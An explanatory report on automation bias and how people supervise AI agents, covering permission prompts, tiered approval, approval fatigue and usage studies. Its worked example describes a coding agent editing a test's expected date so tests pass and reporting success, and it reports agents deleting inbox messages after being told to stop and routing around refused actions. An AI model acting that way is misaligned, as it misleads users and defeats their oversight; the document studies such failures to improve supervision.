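# Automation bias and the supervision of AI agents: how oversight is measured and what counts as adequate

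## What automation bias is and how people supervise AI agents

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it against other evidence. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying airline cockpits, where computers had begun to detect faults and recommend actions, and later researchers found it among doctors, drivers and soldiers. It is now a concern with AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to do things like run commands, edit files or send messages. An agent can take dozens of actions on one instruction, and often only the person who gave the instruction can stop a bad action. Companies and regulators now have to consider how closely people supervise agents and how closely they should. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, mentions automation bias by name.

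In *Automation Bias*, an early experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described people as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one is often sensible because most automated aids are usually right, but it leads to two kinds of mistake.

An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a driver changes lanes without looking over her shoulder because her car's blind-spot warning light is off, and she hits a motorcycle that the sensor missed. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice or approving its wrong action. The same driver makes one if she follows her navigation app's directions into a one-way street, past a sign that forbids the turn.

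Complacency, a related idea, means watching too little. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe a president of Tesla who drove past his exits while testing the company's Autopilot because he was busy with emails and calls. He missed them because he had stopped looking, not because he had weighed the car's advice against the road signs and sided with the car. Automation bias in the narrower sense means letting the machine's output settle a decision, often with contrary evidence at hand. Commission errors are a clearer sign of it, since omission errors can come from either automation bias or complacency. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experiments, report that some researchers stress the different causes of the two and others the overlap. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably.

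Over-reliance, a broader term than automation bias, means relying on a system more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants, for whatever reason. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 article gave the field much of its vocabulary, called this "misuse" and listed monitoring failures and biased decisions among its results. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that someone who misses a problem while using a computer aid may look over-reliant when the cause is something else, in which case more training, the usual remedy, will not help.

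### The flight-simulator experiments

Mosier and her colleagues put professional pilots into simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report an event or reported one wrongly. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the pilots' omission rate as 55% and their commission rate as 0%, but Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of the field gives the commission rate as 100%. The higher figure is probably right, because Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false message.

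People miss events even without automation, so a missed event in a highly automated cockpit is weak evidence of automation bias by itself. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that separates misses caused by automation from those that would happen anyway. Eighty students flew eight short trials on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention, and also had to respond when the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response, while the other half had only the instruments. Skitka told the aided group that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate.

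On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (about 41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (The report's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but its own average implies 59%.) On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six (about 65%). That 65% is a share of directives, not of students. Of the aided students, 23% followed all six directives and only one student followed none.

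The students guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still failed to check it. Their general doubt about the aid evidently did not lead them to doubt it in the moment, whether it gave an alert or gave none. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both types.

The aided group also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. Aided users gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided users on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If those rates held and all errors were equally serious, the aid would have stopped being useful once it was wrong on roughly one event in five. But errors are seldom equally serious, and wrongly stopping one engine can outweigh responding correctly to many gauge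 readings.

Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 more students, all of whom had the aid. Some worked alone, and others shared the monitoring with a partner. Some were told that they *must* verify every directive, and half saw the word "Verify" on the screen each time the aid recommended something. None of these made a measurable difference. Teaching students about omission and commission errors beforehand reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Students with that training followed 2.59 of six wrong directives on average, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training.

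The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit, so the effect may not be the same size among professionals. The failure of the reminder is still relevant because many AI products rely on similar reminders.

### What the reviews found about causes

Parasuraman and Manzey attributed complacency and automation bias to shared mechanisms of attention and decision-making. A person with several things to do shifts attention from what the machine appears to be handling to the work that nobody else will do. On this account, the bias is partly a side effect of using automation as intended, to free people for other tasks.

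Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the research more systematically, with an emphasis on health care. They found 13,821 papers and kept 74. Goddard's thesis contains a fuller version of the review, including a pooled analysis of four studies in which clinicians saw either wrong computer advice or none. The wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In raw numbers, about 54% of decisions were wrong with the advice and about 42% without it, so many of the people who agreed with the computer's mistake would have made a mistake anyway. For this reason Goddard prefers a stricter measure, the share of cases in which someone had the right answer, consulted the system and switched to a wrong one. In four studies that reported it, this happened in 6% to 11% of cases.

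Goddard emphasizes that the strength of the bias depends on how users' trust in the system compares with their confidence in themselves. Physicians who were less sure of their own diagnosis accepted the computer's more readily. Heavy workload and time pressure generally make people rely more on the aid, although at least one study found that harder trials made participants look more closely. More people followed wrong advice when it was displayed prominently, and displays that gave instructions seemed riskier than displays that showed status information. Making people accountable for their decisions reduced the bias in two studies but not among Mosier's pilots, although the pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

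Experience gives only partial protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Dratsch's team had invented the product and chosen a high error rate, so these numbers do not predict what happens in a clinic, but they do show that experts gave up answers they could reach unaided.

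### The opposite error

People also reject good automated advice. Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse", and more recent authors call it algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues describe a military case involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, in which a bias against the automation caused harm.

The medical studies give an idea of the harm from disuse. In one that Goddard reviewed, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using an information system and 50% afterwards, even though they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases. A clinician who ignored the system would have avoided those errors but missed far more corrections. Romeo and Conti accordingly treat the goal as calibration, which means relying on a system only when it is right. A user who refuses every action an agent proposes will never approve a dangerous one, but will also get no work done. Any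 form of supervision should therefore be judged by how well it distinguishes bad actions from good ones.

### How a coding agent works from the user's side

Coding agents, which write and change software, are a convenient example, and much of the debate about supervision concerns them. Products use different names and default settings, but their parts are much the same.

The user types a request. A language model reads it and produces a tool call, which is a structured request for one action, such as opening a file, replacing some lines or running a command. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next tool call. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, and a session is a series of turns with one user.

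Several controls sit between a tool call and its effect:

- A sandbox is a set of technical limits on what the agent's actions can reach. It might let commands write only inside the project folder and block most network traffic. It works whether or not anyone is watching, but it does nothing about a bad edit inside the folder.
- A permission prompt is a request that the user approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. It shows the command or the changed lines and usually offers a third choice, to approve and not ask again for actions like this one.
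- That third choice creates an allow-rule, a standing permission for a pattern of actions. A rule for the project's test command is narrow. A rule for any command that starts a Python script is very broad, because a script can do almost anything the user can.
- A permission mode sets the policy for the session as a whole. In the strictest mode the agent can read and plan but change nothing. A common default lets it read freely and prompts for edits and commands, and a looser mode lets edits through as well. Under auto-approve, actions go ahead without a person approving each one, sometimes with an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place, and sometimes with no reviewer at all.

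The user can also interrupt the agent, usually with a single key, and inspect the finished work. For code, this means reading a "diff", which lists every line the agent added or removed.

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong due date on some invoices. The agent reads three files without prompting him, because reading doesn't require approval in the default mode. It then asks to run the project's tests. The owner approves and ticks "don't ask again", which creates an allow-rule. One test fails, for an invoice issued at the end of January. The agent proposes a change to the function that calculates dates, and the owner reads the four changed lines and approves them. He expects more edits, so he switches to the mode that allows edits without asking.

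Next the agent issues a command to download a package for handling dates. The sandbox blocks the network, and the owner sees a prompt to approve or refuse running the command outside it. He has never heard of the package, so he refuses and tells the agent to use the tools already in the language. A minute later he notices that the agent has edited the invoice's layout, which he didn't ask it to do. He interrupts, tells it to leave the layout alone and lets it carry on in a new turn. The agent finishes and reports that all the tests pass.

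The owner now opens the diff. It shows changes to the date function and to the test file, where the agent has changed the expected date in one test to match what the program produces. The bug is still there, and he will see it if he reads that far. If he stops at "all tests pass", he makes an omission error, because he misses a problem that nothing flagged. The mode he had chosen did not prompt him about the edit. Approving the unknown package because the agent proposed it would have been a commission error. He was attentive for most of this session, but the mistake could still get through where he had reasonably asked for fewer interruptions.

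### From one recommendation to a sequence of actions

In Skitka's experiment, the aid made a recommendation and the student pressed the button. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping recommendation, decision and execution apart. A recommendation changes nothing if the person does nothing, but an agent running under auto-approve acts anyway. Inattention alone can therefore have effects that used to require a wrong decision.

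Agents also give people more to review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that overseers of earlier AI systems had a single output to judge, such as a risk score, while an agent's user faces a stream of plans, tool calls and results that arrives faster than anyone can properly review it. The user is also trying to get a job done while supervising the agent. The paper describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they approve. It is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, so it explains why fatigue is plausible better than it establishes how common fatigue is.

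Judging actions one at a time also misses some of the danger. Reading a file of passwords may be harmless, and so may sending a request to an outside server, but doing the first and then the second may leak the passwords. An early mistake can carry through the rest of a plan, so that each later step looks reasonable given the one before.

Checking is also harder for the shop owner than it was for the students in the simulator. The students could verify the aid by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, while the shop owner has to read code and work out what it does in January. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review, report that undue trust becomes more likely as verification gets harder. That suggests the old laboratory conditions made oversight easier in this respect. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that operators lose the skills they need to step in as the machine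 does more, suggests the same. Software has one advantage over flying in that a user can undo many bad edits, but a deleted database or a sent email is harder to undo.

People who accept most of this still disagree about what counts as adequate oversight of an agent. Some think a person should approve each risky action before the agent takes it. Others would have the user let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something looks wrong. A third group would have an automated reviewer handle most approvals and leave people the few cases that need their attention. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to redesign agents around the person who oversees them, so that supervision fits what people can attend to and understand.

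## The case for human approval of each risky action

An early proposal for supervising agents is that they should stop and ask before doing anything serious. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) argued that some decisions, such as making a large irreversible payment, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance that the agent will get them wrong.

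They also imagined a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. An approval prompt before the purchase would probably have prevented this. The user would have needed no technical knowledge to answer it correctly, because she knew she wanted to bake a cake.

Perhaps the best reason to ask the user is that she knows her own intentions. A model reviewing the purchase has only her instruction to go on, and she may have left out things that seemed obvious. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while a coding agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they requested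 (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People are well placed to spot mistakes about intent, but many of these mistakes happen in ordinary edits, which a rule that stops only risky actions would let through.

Another reason to require approval is that the program around the model holds the tool call until the user answers the permission prompt. This is more secure than telling the model to ask first, because the model can fail to follow that instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop.

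Human approval matters more in long tasks because, as Shavit and colleagues point out, rare failures compound over many actions. If an agent gets 99.5% of its actions right and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 200 actions is about 63%. Requiring approval before the few actions that could do lasting damage limits the harm from such an error.

Approval also helps establish who was responsible. In the cheesecake case, the model's developer, the company that built the assistant, the user and even the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. A record of approvals shows who approved what and when. But people can use that record to blame an approver who had no real chance of understanding the request. Among the developers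 Wu studied, 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Only 20% kept logs of agent actions or audited them.

### Every action or only the risky ones

In the simplest version of this view, the user approves every action. Shavit and colleagues worried that so many approvals would turn the user into a "rubber stamp". They suggested requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and giving the user a ledger of everything else, provided that actions the user sees only afterwards are easier to reverse.

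Later guides turn this into rules that sort actions by risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three tiers. Safe actions such as searches go ahead, recoverable ones go ahead with a notice so the user can undo them, and irreversible or high-stakes ones wait for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a rule that checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then a list of permitted ones, and refers any action on neither list to a person. It classifies actions by whether the user can undo them and by how much damage they would do if wrong.

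The table applies both rules to five things the shop owner's agent might do. The last column is based on settings that a fairly cautious owner might choose.

| Action | Can the owner undo it? | Go ahead, notify or ask | Forbid, permit or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search old invoices for wrong due dates | Nothing to undo | Goes ahead | Permitted |
| Edit the function that calculates dates | Yes, from the version history | Goes ahead with a notice | Permitted |
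| Email corrected invoices to 30 customers | No | Goes ahead with a notice | Asks |
| Refund £400 in late fees | Only if the customers pay it back | Asks | Asks |
| Delete the customer database and its backups | No | Asks | Forbidden |

Requiring approval for every action would produce five prompts. Each of the tiered rules produces two, but they differ on the emails and the database. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists sending email as recoverable, alongside editing a file. That seems wrong for a message to 30 customers, who will already have the invoices by the time the owner reads the notice. A forbidden tier is useful for the database, because an owner who would never want the agent to delete it gains nothing from a prompt that he might approve by accident.

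Agent products combine these methods. According to its system card, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email (a "watch mode"), and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back to the user, who can change the details of an action before it runs. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI calls for approval when an action is high-stakes or irreversible, and when an agent behaves unusually or reaches a limit the user has set.

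A tiered rule depends on how accurately actions are sorted by risk. Yan built a program that used a language model to classify tools by their likely consequences, such as spending money or deleting things, and simulated a user who forbade each category in turn. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of those that did not. The test set deliberately included difficult tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. But the program judged each tool by its name and description, not by what the agent was using it for. This is a serious weakness with coding agents, since the same command-line tool can list a folder or erase it.

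### What developers say they approve

Wu and colleagues recruited developers in August and September 2026 through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform that pays study participants. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. Most of the rejected submissions (251) came from people who finished in under 13 minutes, which the researchers treated as a sign of careless or fraudulent answers. The remaining respondents lived in 25 countries, but 64% were in the United States and 79% used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They are not a representative sample of developers, and Wu's team does not claim that they are.

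The developers' preferences fit the case for tiered approval quite well. About 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent went beyond the request, 59% wanted a check-in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. Overall, 63% said they currently required approval or warnings before risky actions.

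Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. These included reading files that contain secrets and running destructive commands. Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. We therefore can't infer much about how carefully someone reads permission prompts from how carefully they read code.

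The 61% is easy to overstate because it includes any developer who often approved at least one of the seven types of action without close review. For each type alone, a minority of all respondents said they often did this, from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents (odds ratio 2.76, 95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show whether awareness of the risks led to less careful review or developers who approved freely ran into more incidents.

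The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types. Some of them may work inside strict sandboxes or have colleagues who check the result, which would make a quick approval less dangerous. Still, these results don't suggest that high stakes alone make people read prompts.

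These figures are all self-reported. People forget, and they may describe themselves as more careful than they are, in which case the true rates are worse. But a quick approval is often reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless. The survey also did not cover allow-rules, so some respondents may have seen far fewer requests than others, and it did not record whether the actions people approved quickly did any damage.

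### How practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked more closely at how people answer permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, half of them working in Sweden, and then based a survey on the interviews. Of the 115 people who responded to the survey, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Yet 70% also said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with the 48%, which is a reason to treat both figures with caution. Many looked at only part of a request, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

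People sort requests by risk on their own. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% would never give it administrator rights, but only 23% ruled out deletion altogether. One interviewee preferred to delete things personally and kept backups in case of mistakes. Tiered approval would build a habit that many users already have into the product.

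That habit weakens with repetition and under pressure. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Interviewees with deadlines described approving without much thought. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference. The *Hitchhiker's Guide*, by contrast, suggests that if users always approve a type of action, the system might start to approve it automatically. Salerno's evidence makes this look risky, because the system would treat a tired user's clicks as permission for future actions.

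Refusals can be ambiguous too. A "deny" button does not distinguish "don't open my password file" from "don't do anything that needs my password." One interviewee turned down several requests while debugging, and the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits behind the refusals. Shavit and colleagues had anticipated a more extreme case, in which an agent that is forbidden to take an action emails someone and persuades them to take it. Salerno's team wants users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single step.

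This study has much the same weaknesses as Wu's. The participants were volunteers from professional networks and online communities, and the researchers did not watch them work. But two separate groups of respondents report a similar gap between the control they want and the attention they give.

### Whether prompts can keep people's attention

Critics of approval prompts say that approval fatigue makes this gap unavoidable. Psychologists call the loss of attention to a repeated message habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer security warnings, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures.

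Some of that drop is harmless, since nobody needs 15 seconds to reread a message they already know. Agent prompts are more troublesome because the box looks the same each time while the command inside it changes, so a user who has learned to respond to the box will miss the command. Telling people to concentrate may not help much. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes habituation to repeated warnings in both behaviour and the brain's response. In Skitka's simulator, the word "Verify" on the screen made no measurable difference to the students.

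Supporters of approval can reply that this is an argument against prompts that are badly designed or too frequent. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reports that attention recovers after a period without the warning, and that changing a warning's appearance counters the decline. Users may therefore pay more attention to an agent that asks three times a day than to one that asks every minute. Prompts could also give users more information to judge by. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends showing the action, the agent's reason for it, what will change and how to undo it. It also recommends grouping related requests, so that five file edits produce one prompt. Grouping may also help users notice steps that are dangerous only in combination.

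Wu's survey offers some indirect support for better explanations. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. A diff gives developers something concrete to check, though those who inspect diffs may be more careful people. Wu and colleagues list as a hypothesis for future studies that previews lead to better decisions.

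Yan tested the claim about fewer prompts more directly, with disappointing results. In the study, 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

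In this experiment, fewer prompts did not lead to more scrutiny. The people who decided on every action saw 18 prompts and blocked 59.6% of the overreach (their catch rate) and 5.9% of the necessary actions (their false alarm rate). Those with the model saw ten prompts and blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Those with their own rules saw 10.9 prompts on average and blocked about 40%.

The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left them to decide on each request those rules covered. They approved 67% of the overreach in these requests, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action. Yan cannot say why the rule-setters were more lenient. They saw only the requests that their own rules sent to them, and assignment to the groups was not fully random because Yan put all the later recruits in the rule-setting group.

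There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The first group made its eighteen decisions in an average of 142 seconds in total, which left little time for fatigue to set in, so a shorter list of prompts had little fatigue to reduce. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake. The definition of overreach also includes some actions that a user might welcome. In the group that decided on everything, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which seems mostly harmless. But the pattern is the same without the phone call. The approval rates for the other six actions are 32% for people who decided on everything, 40% for those with the model and 61% for those with their own rules.

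Every action involving private information in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the assigned tasks. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They did not know what the agent would request, and keeping the decision open must have seemed prudent. Yan suggests that the settings page should show examples of the requests users would receive under an "ask" rule, and roughly how many to expect. When users are sure they would never want an action, "never" is the safer choice because it still works when they are distracted.

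## The case for watching the agent and stepping in when needed

A user can let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. A driving instructor supervises a learner this way, watching the road and using a second brake pedal if she needs to stop the car. The main evidence for supervising agents this way comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. It argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", whether or not a person approves every action.

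In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they already watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, reports a smaller survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

The instructor's method works because she is watching and the brake acts at once. A person supervising an agent may not be watching, and an intervention may not take effect at once. In Claude Code, the user can type a correction, which the agent receives when the tool calls under way finish, or press Escape to stop the agent immediately. But the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that stopping the agent does not undo finished file changes or actions outside the computer. If the shop owner presses Escape after the agent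 has emailed ten of his 30 customers, he can prevent only the remaining 20 emails.

### Anthropic's two sources of data

Anthropic studied Claude Code and its own public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. In Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions and measure how long the agent worked and how often users stopped it. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software.

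The API data covered thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but only as separate tool calls. Anthropic could not reliably link calls from the same task, so it could miss harm that came only from their combination. It also could not see whether a person reviewed the work later in the customer's own system, or whether an action was real or part of a test.

Anthropic measured turn lengths directly by timing the agent. It relied on Claude's judgement for less tangible qualities, such as task complexity and whether a person was involved. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

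### What users do as they gain experience

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic attributes the two trends to a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong or needs redirecting. If so, the extra interruptions are a sign that people who have stopped approving each action are still watching.

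The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, whereas better models alone would have produced a jump at each release, so Anthropic suspects that users were also gaining trust and attempting more ambitious tasks. It suggests that the later fall came because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

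The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article about the study, reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Many turns end before there is anything to interrupt, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. The interrupt rate in the longest turns would better indicate whether users are watching the agent.

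Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic sees this and the longer turns as evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

Anthropic inferred active monitoring when interruptions rose with users' experience, but when interventions fell among its own staff, it inferred that people could safely step in less. Both inferences may be right, since the first is based on users with different amounts of experience and the second on a workforce over time as the product improved. But if a rise and a fall can both be good signs, the number of interventions is a weak measure of how well people supervise.

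### Whether more interruptions mean closer watching

Several other things could make experienced users interrupt more. One, which Anthropic acknowledges in a note, is that they take on harder tasks. People in its data interrupted more on complex tasks, so a shift towards such tasks would raise the interruption rate even if nobody watched more closely.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, gives this explanation some support. It estimated, based on prices in freelance job postings, that the value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. This suggests that people were giving the agent more substantial work, although the figure shows a trend over time and doesn't compare new users with experienced ones.

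The same study found that a prompt from a novice at the task set off about five actions, while a prompt from an expert set off about 12. A turn with more actions gives the user more chances to interrupt it. If novices interrupted 5% of five-action turns, they would interrupt once per 100 actions. Experts who interrupted 9% of 12-action turns would do so once per 133 actions. Interruptions could therefore become more common per turn but rarer per action. This calculation is only an illustration, because expertise at a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code.

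Default settings could also contribute to the extra interruptions. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Users could refuse an action at the prompt, but once they had turned prompts off, they had to interrupt the agent instead. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore have replaced refusals, in which case total checking could have stayed the same or fallen.

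This switch probably doesn't explain the whole rise, however. Suppose people interrupted at one fixed rate with prompts and another with auto-approve, regardless of experience, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approve went from 20% to 40% of sessions, the two rates would have to be about 1% with prompts and 21% with auto-approve. That gap is very wide, so something else probably changed too.

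Alternatively, the experienced users may have differed from newer users from the start. Anthropic restricted the auto-approve and interruption figures to people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out on 18 February must have averaged about five sessions a day. Such unusually heavy users may have been more willing to interrupt, or to auto-approve, on their first day. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between types of work explained only 2.1%. Following the same users over time would show how much they changed.

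Even if users did change, the people who auto-approve may not be the people who interrupt. One group might turn off prompts and stop watching while another watches closely and interrupts often, and the average rates of auto-approval and interruption would both rise. The most useful number would be the interrupt rate in auto-approved sessions alone. Wu's survey gives some reason to doubt that people offset greater autonomy with more care elsewhere. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. But the survey did not measure how often they interrupted.

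The reasons for interrupting are also mostly mundane. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions into groups, of which these were the most common:

- The user supplied missing technical context or a correction (32%).
- The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%).
- The user had received enough help to continue alone (7%).
- The user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing the result (7%).
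- The user changed the requirements (5%).

These groups cover 68% of interruptions, and none of them involves stopping a dangerous action. Some of the remaining interruptions may have been for safety, but safety evidently isn't a leading reason. The corrections suggest that users were following the work, but someone who interrupts because the agent is hanging may have noticed only the delay.

### What the public API data show

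Claude classified 73% of tool calls on the public API as having some form of human involvement. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws, which are probably the hardest to check. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks.

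Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as an upper bound because, when the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always correct that no person was involved but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates comments handles text written by people who aren't supervising it. Correcting such mistakes would lower the 73%, but counting review that happens later, outside Anthropic's view, would raise it. The bound therefore applies only to involvement visible in the context of each call.

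Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This supports relying on stepping in, since most mistakes could still be repaired. But a single task can involve many calls. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each. If tasks on the API also took 40 actions, and irreversible actions were spread randomly among them, about 27% of tasks would contain at least one. These actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so the share of tasks would be lower, but it could still be well above 0.8%.

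### When the agent stops to ask

Agents can also start an intervention by stopping to ask the user a question. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that it could recognize its own uncertainty to some degree. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

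Anthropic considers these stops a form of oversight and wants other developers to train models to ask when they are uncertain. It also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Stopping to ask offers the least protection when the agent is confident but wrong. The shop owner's agent, for instance, changed the expected date in a test and reported success without asking him.

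*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a different result with data from outside Anthropic. The study collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. This average covers all tasks, not just the most complex. The study also counted only questions the agent asked through a special question tool, so it may have missed questions asked in ordinary text. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they appear to, but Anthropic's finding doesn't establish that agents generally ask more often than people interrupt.

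### Later figures

More recent data broadly confirm that most turns are short and a few are very long. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports on Claude Code use at companies that share their data with Jellyfish, which combines that data with records of the code the companies produce.

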